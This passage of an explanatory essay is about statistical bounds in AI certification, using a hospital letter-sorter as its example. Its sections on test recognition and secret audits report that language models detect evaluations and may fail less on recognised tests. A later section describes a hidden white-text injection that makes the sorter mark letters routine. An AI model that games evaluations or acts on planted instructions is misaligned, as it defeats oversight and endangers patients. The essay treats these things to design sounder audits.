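A correlation of 0 means that failures don't cluster by clinic, and 1 means that the sorter fails on all of a clinic's letters or none. Suppose the hospital tests 30 letters from each of 100 clinics and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 3,000 letters are worth only about 770 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound is about 3.9 per 1,000 instead of 1. (This is an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result less convincing.)

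Correlation between answers can reduce the effective sample size just as much in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers from real language models, an average of 20 per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, which made them worth about 407 independent answers. Published reports don't always give enough detail to correct for this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response that users would experience.

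If the hospital draws letters one by one at random from the whole year, the usual bound holds for that year's letters, however strongly failures cluster by clinic. The bound doesn't cover clinics outside the sample, so a supplier's test at three hospitals is weak evidence for a fourth, even with 100,000 letters. A tester who has only clustered data can use the clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts from the social sciences. But if the test found no failures, those errors are zero, and the tester has to assume how strongly failures are correlated within a cluster.

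### Systems that recognise a test

A sorter built on a large language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic wrote in its technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised when it was being tested. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports a similar statement from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute found that two Claude models could distinguish tests from real use when asked, although it confirmed no case of sabotage in the four models it studied.

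*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers from the institute, measured how well 12 real models could tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers showed each model records of both and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of three companies did best in its family. Because the researchers asked directly, the figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

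Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 open models, also found that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in one. Still, test recognition makes it hard to vouch for any particular model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

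Even a moderate change in behaviour would matter for the hospital. Suppose a sorter fails on 2 in 1,000 real letters but on only 0.8 in 1,000 of those it recognises as tests. Its chance of passing the test that allows 12 failures in 19,440 letters would be about 22% if it recognised them all, and less than one in a million if it recognised none.

### Audits drawn secretly from live traffic

deVadoss would solve this by hiding the test among real cases. Before the first letter arrives, an auditor draws a random list of letter numbers and publishes a code calculated from the list. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor can't change the list later without a mismatch. The sorter processes every letter as usual. Afterwards, independent judges check its decisions on the listed letters, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can compare it with the code. Since the sorter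 can't know which letters are on the list, its failure rate on them is the same, on average, as on all the others.

The table shows the chance of a false certificate for a system that fails 60% less often on cases it recognises. The failure limit is 5% and the audit has 400 cases. The chances are calculated exactly from assumed behaviour, and the paper does not test a real system in such an audit.

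| True failure rate | Ordinary audit, system recognises half the cases | Ordinary audit, system recognises all cases | Secret audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.087 | 0.743 | 0.002 |
| 8% | 0.005 | 0.371 | less than 0.001 |
| 10% | less than 0.001 | 0.122 | less than 0.001 |

Keeping the audit list secret doesn't help if the supplier decides which listed letters count as failures, because the supplier can approve them all. Statistics can't supply independent judging, so deVadoss treats it as a requirement for institutions to meet. The judging must also stay hidden from the sorter until it has made its decision. Otherwise, a sorter with access to patient files could detect that a clinician had just opened one for review.

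Patients also need protection during the audit, because the sorter hasn't passed yet. Shadow deployment would protect them, but the sorter must not be able to distinguish it from normal use, or the hospital will have the same problem.

### Attackers and next year's patients

Even a perfect audit measures only how often the sorter fails on the letters it normally receives, and an attacker can choose letters that make it fail. Suppose a sentence in invisible white text makes the sorter mark any letter routine. Ordinary letters don't contain it, so a random sample of 20,000 won't reveal the weakness. If an attacker then breaks into clinics' computers and adds the sentence to 1% of the year's letters, the sorter will mark all 2,000 of them routine, including about 200 urgent ones, which is enough to use up the hospital's annual budget for missed urgent letters.

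Such weaknesses are common in real language models. In December 2025 the UK government reported that its AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding one was taking longer than before. Those safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for a medical sorter.

The hospital can hire people to attack the sorter, but it can't count each attempt as a separate trial, as it can with randomly chosen letters, because attackers learn from each attempt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial. A failed campaign is good evidence of safety only if the same attackers usually succeed against unsafe systems and rarely succeed against acceptable ones. If, for illustration, their success rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the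 sorter is unsafe by a factor of 9. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against unsafe systems, the hospital would have to let the attackers try a sorter with a known weakness. The result would still be weak evidence about attackers who use other methods.

The sample also excludes next year's patients, so no bound calculated from this year's letters can rule out a change in the letters that arrive later. Monitoring can detect some changes after they begin. The sorter may even cause a change. If family doctors notice that letters mentioning rapid weight loss go to the urgent queue, they may mention it more often, and the hospital's letters will no longer resemble the ones it tested. deVadoss leaves this problem open. The hospital can limit the damage by repeating the test every three months instead of once a year, but its clinicians would have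 to reread four times as many letters.

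## Why do so few certificates state a statistical bound?

Few certificates state a statistical bound, mostly for practical reasons. Statisticians have methods for most of what certification rules require of an AI system.

| Demand | Method that could supply the evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy | Upper confidence bound from a random sample | Nobody has set the limit |
| Robustness | Random tests for ordinary disturbances, attack campaigns for hostile ones | Attackers don't choose inputs at random |
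| Subgroup performance | A separate bound for each group | Too few labelled cases |
| Monitoring | A betting monitor fed with rechecked cases | Experts have to keep rechecking |
| Updates | A new test for each version, with a shared error allowance | Versions change faster than testers can label cases |

### An industry that does state a bound

Any explanation also has to account for the exceptions. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, certifies the fingerprint and face recognition that people use to sign in to their devices. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets a statistical bound for these products. At the level called BioLevel 2+, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the rate at which a product accepts a stranger, not the observed rate, must be below 1 in 10,000. A FIDO-accredited laboratory runs the test on 245 subjects.

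An 80% interval is looser than the 95% bound in the hospital example. A product exactly at the limit would pass 10% of the time if the interval is two-sided, or 20% if it is one-sided. But the rule does allow for chance, and the FIDO Alliance therefore expects makers to aim for much better than the limit, so that an unlucky test doesn't keep them from being certified.

FIDO has an advantage that the hospital lacks, which is that its correct answers are almost free. The laboratory knows who each subject is, so it can compare everyone with everyone else:

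245 × 244 ÷ 2 = 29,890 pairs of strangers.

If the product confuses none of the pairs, the rule of 3/n gives a 95% bound of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The pairs aren't fully independent, since each subject appears in 244 of them, and several fingers of one person may count as separate subjects. The bound covers only strangers who present their own face or finger, and laboratories test fakes separately.

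### Who could set the limit

FIDO's example weakens the most common explanation, which is that nobody has the authority to say how many failures are acceptable. An industry body, rather than a parliament, chose 1 in 10,000. Such a body can also revise its numbers. An early draft allowed products to reject 3% of genuine users, and the 2020 version allowed 5%.

The explanation works better for general laws such as the EU AI Act, but even there it explains only the missing limit, not the missing margin of error. Most bounds are probably missing simply because the rules don't require them. FIDO does require a bound, and manufacturers pay for the test.

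### What correct answers cost

Labelled cases are much harder to obtain in some fields than in others. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo et al., 2026) reports tests of two systems that companies already use. One detects credit card fraud, and its test data included 9,033 known frauds among about 109 million transactions. The other estimates the free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. An expert had to work out an acceptable range for each photograph by hand, and the test included only 42 photographs.

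The hospital is somewhere in between. One clinician can reread enough letters in about 100 hours to establish an overall bound if no failures turn up, so cost is a poor reason to omit one. Cost is a good reason to omit a separate bound for a group that sends 1% of the letters. Automatic graders may not help much with such a small group. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a paper on free software for analysing AI tests, cites evidence that prediction-powered inference, which combines automatic grades with human labels, performs poorly when there are very few human labels.

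### What assessors know how to check

Many assessors come from quality management. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, notes that American aviation certification requires third-party auditors to complete training in a quality-management standard. AI auditing has no equivalent yet. Fewer than 5% of the documents in the review refer to an established standard or certification, and over half don't specify who the auditor is. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also finds a shortage of agreed metrics and of training for auditors.

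For medical devices, opinions differ on whether a lack of expertise is the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, another review, reports that several authors think too few notified bodies can assess AI and that authorities know too little about how to judge training data. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* expresses doubt that notified bodies are equipped to review large datasets. By contrast, *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on assessing medical AI under the Act, describes "substantial expertise and experience" among manufacturers and notified bodies, and predicts that the remaining challenges will be administrative and legal.

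*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* describes the notified bodies' own guide to assessing medical AI as a detailed questionnaire. This fits the view that assessors prefer questions about process, though a questionnaire could easily include questions about how many cases were tested and how many failed.

Direct evidence is missing. No published survey seems to have asked notified bodies or model validators why they don't demand a confidence bound. The nearest studies asked about other things:

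- *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* concerns restrictions on certificates for high-risk devices in general. Only 13 of the 40 bodies replied. If they are typical, a certificate that lapses when the case mix changes would be a big departure from current practice.
- *“Appropriateness” of Clinical Data Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745* interviewed reviewers about the clinical data they would accept, but for a device that inflates the abdomen during surgery.
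- SHAIPED, a research project, has a questionnaire that asks organisations how they use real-world data when they deal with medical AI.
- *Audit Cards* (2025) interviewed people who evaluate AI models about how to report an evaluation.

Until someone asks the question directly, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to training and how much to the rules that assessors apply.

### Liability and doubtful assumptions

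Providers may avoid issuing statistical certificates because a claimant's lawyer could compare the declared failure rate with the actual one, though deVadoss counts this as an advantage of such certificates. This explanation rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence. One weakness is that the EU AI Act will require providers to declare an accuracy level anyway, and adding a bound makes that declaration safer. A supplier that finds 2 failures in 2,000 letters can declare "99.9% accurate" or "at least 99.7% accurate, with 95% confidence". The second claim is easier to defend in court but looks worse in a brochure beside a competitor's 99.9%, so competition may discourage bounds more than liability does.

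A bound also depends on assumptions that assessors can rarely be sure of, such as that the test letters resemble next year's and that the clinicians noticed every failure. But an accuracy figure without a bound depends on the same assumptions, and regulators routinely accept such figures. Doubts about the sample are a reason to distrust both numbers, so they don't justify leaving out the bound.

Closed models add another difficulty. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions. They found that a provider building on another company's model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. A statistical bound can be calculated without that information, but it applies only if the model stays the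 same after testing, which a customer may be unable to check.

### The case for process evidence

The best argument for auditing processes is that some faults can't be found by any feasible test. Suppose the software around the hospital's sorter can't read the date 29 February and files every letter that arrives that day as routine. The hospital receives about 800 referrals on a working day, 80 of them urgent, so on 29 February 2028 the fault would misfile about 80 urgent letters, two-fifths of the number of misses allowed for the whole year. Clinicians could reread every letter from 2027 without finding the fault, but an engineer who asked how the program handles unusual dates might find it in an afternoon.

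Process evidence also lasts longer. A bound applies to one version of the software, but a supplier that reviews its changes carefully will probably do so for the next version too.

A precise number can also mislead people who would have been cautious without it. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers on AI agent reliability warn that benchmark scores can diverge from results in deployment. A margin of error on the benchmark score doesn't show how large that difference is. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, describe a guide by European public audit institutions that lists an excessive focus on numerical metrics as a risk, because compliance and fairness may suffer. The fraud detector illustrates this risk. Its owners required it to catch 98% of frauds, which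 a program that blocked every payment would also do. The certified figure doesn't cover false alarms. The detector raised 10,365 false alarms and 8,951 correct ones, so most of its alarms were wrong, although it flagged only about one legitimate payment in 10,500.

Process evidence doesn't specify a failure rate, so no number of failures can prove it wrong. Suppose the hospital has two certificates, one stating that it has a sound procedure for testing its sorter and the other that the sorter fails on at most 1 letter in 1,000. A year later, clinicians reread 20,000 random letters and find 40 failures. A sorter within its limit would produce a count that high less than once in 10,000 tests, so the second claim no longer holds. The 40 failures don't refute the first certificate, though an auditor could do so by finding that the hospital had skipped its own procedure.

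Tests also find faults that a check of documents alone could miss. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue of questions to assess a program that reads facial expressions for an art installation. Technical testing revealed problems with reliability. They also found that the data contained too little information on race and age to assess fairness, so they had to change the datasets.

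Both sides are right about different faults. A fault that affects one letter in 1,000 will appear in a random sample of 3,000 about 95% of the time. One that affects one letter in 200,000 will appear only 1.5% of the time. Testing is therefore better evidence about common faults, while a hospital has to rely mainly on design and review for very rare ones. Current certificates often use process evidence for both.

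### A capability index

Albertini and colleagues try to fit a bound into ordinary quality assurance. The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 lists functional correctness among the qualities of an AI system, but leaves the metrics and thresholds to whoever applies it. Their method has four steps. The people responsible for the system set a limit, and testers draw a random sample from each important type of case. The testers then calculate a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping and turn it into a capability index, an idea from factory quality control:

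index = (average result − limit) ÷ (average result − lower end of interval).

An index below 1 means that the interval extends past the limit. The method classes this as unacceptable and an index above 2 as excellent. For a failure rate, the formula uses the upper end of the interval instead. The hospital's test with 9 failures in 20,000 letters would score (1 − 0.45) ÷ (0.79 − 0.45), or about 1.6.

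The last row of the table gives the interval that the exact method produces from the same counts.

| | Deck space | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 70% of photographs right | 98% of frauds caught |
| Result | 35 of 42 (83%) | 8,951 of 9,033 (99.1%) |
| Published 95% interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.6% to 99.7% |
| Published index | 1.12 | 1.98 |
| Exact 95% interval | 68.6% to 93.0% | 98.9% to 99.3% |

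Whether the deck system passes depends on the formula. The exact interval starts below the limit, which would lower the index to about 0.9, or unacceptable. But the system would just pass a one-sided test with a 5% certification error, because a system that was right exactly 70% of the time would do this well in only 3.8% of tests. The evidence from 42 photographs is borderline, and Albertini and colleagues recommend continued monitoring. The published fraud interval is nearly three times as wide as the counts imply, which is a conservative error.

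The method would not work for a very good sorter, because bootstrapping a test with no failures gives a zero-width interval, which makes the formula divide by zero. With the exact bound instead, 2,000 letters without a failure would give an index of 0.67.

Four practitioners, including one from each project, said in interviews that they would use the method. One of them doubted that stakeholders could always name a limit for very abstract problems, and asked what the index adds when a system is obviously good or bad. The interviews are encouraging but thin evidence. Both systems are in production, and the trial didn't show whether a low index would stop a release.

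### Thresholds that others can contest

Paul and Nandy's Governance-as-Code proposal turns the EU AI Act's requirements into 43 automatic checks that run before and after a release. When a check needs a threshold that the Act doesn't supply, the provider declares one and the software records it with its source, so an assessor who thinks it is too low can object.

One of the two systems tested was a chatbot that gives regulated financial advice. The checks and their human follow-up took 18 hours and found the same eight problems as a manual audit that took 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing what the software had flagged. One problem was that the company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing it. Over three rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, while the system's official documentation stayed the same. This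 finding combined process and performance evidence, since one check detected the rebuild and a fixed set of 500 questions measured the rise in invented content.

The robustness check compares the measured rate with the threshold and makes no allowance for chance. With a threshold of 99.93%, a system that resisted all 200 simulated attacks in a test would pass, although the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.5%. Replacing the measured rate with a bound would be a small change to the code, but the system would then have to resist about 4,300 random attacks without a failure to show that it meets the threshold.

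Another check does calculate a sample size. The company was reviewing 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, which Paul and Nandy call far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. Whether 50 is far too few depends on the aim. Reviewers need 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer if 5% are bad, but about 385 to estimate any rate to within five percentage points. The share of traffic reviewed hardly affects either number.

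### NIST's work on statistics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to report AI test results properly. Its publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analyses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. As NIST's *New Report* explains, an accuracy score can measure how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark or estimate how well it would do on all similar questions. The estimate is less certain because the benchmark is only a sample of those questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

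The hospital cares about the second question because it wants to know how the sorter will handle letters that nobody has tested. If it ran the same 300 letters through the sorter ten times, it would learn a good deal about those 300, but it wouldn't have as much evidence about untested letters as it would from running 3,000 different ones.

Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. This model often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It would probably help the hospital less, because a sorter that almost never fails provides little information about which letters are hard.

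None of this work is a certification rule yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The report on a NIST pilot evaluation lists measurement uncertainty as something NIST is still developing. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary testing programme that keeps its data secret from developers and will publish scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). It began with three tests and results from one model.

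### What accredited laboratories already do

Laboratories that test water, steel or toys have dealt with this problem for years. ISO/IEC 17025 requires them to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. If a laboratory states that a product meets a limit, it also needs a decision rule for how to take that uncertainty into account. IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a page from an accreditation body, stresses that accreditation covers technical competence in specific tests as well as the management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system.

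Suppose the limit for lead in water is 10 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory measures 9.6, plus or minus 0.8. Under the simplest rule, the water passes because 9.6 is below 10. Under a stricter rule, the water fails because the laboratory subtracts the uncertainty from the limit and passes only readings up to 9.2. Laboratories call this margin a guard band. China's standard for generative AI has no guard band, but the hospital's test does, because it allows at most 12 failures in 19,440 letters, or 0.62 per 1,000, and the limit is 1 per 1,000.

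Accreditation forces the laboratory and its customer to choose a decision rule and write it down, but they can agree on the simple rule, so accreditation doesn't guarantee a strict test. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, lists international guidance on decision rules among its publications for laboratories. Laboratories often struggle to estimate their uncertainty correctly, according to IntuitionLabs' *ISO/IEC 17025*, a vendor's guide.

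Applying this to AI would require an agreed test method for each task, as FIDO has for face recognition. Accreditation bodies have so far focused instead on how assessors use AI in their own work. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* introduces two bulletins that advise assessors on this and add no new requirements. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory's results relate only to the items it tested or sampled, so its bound for the sorter would cover only the year that the test letters came from.
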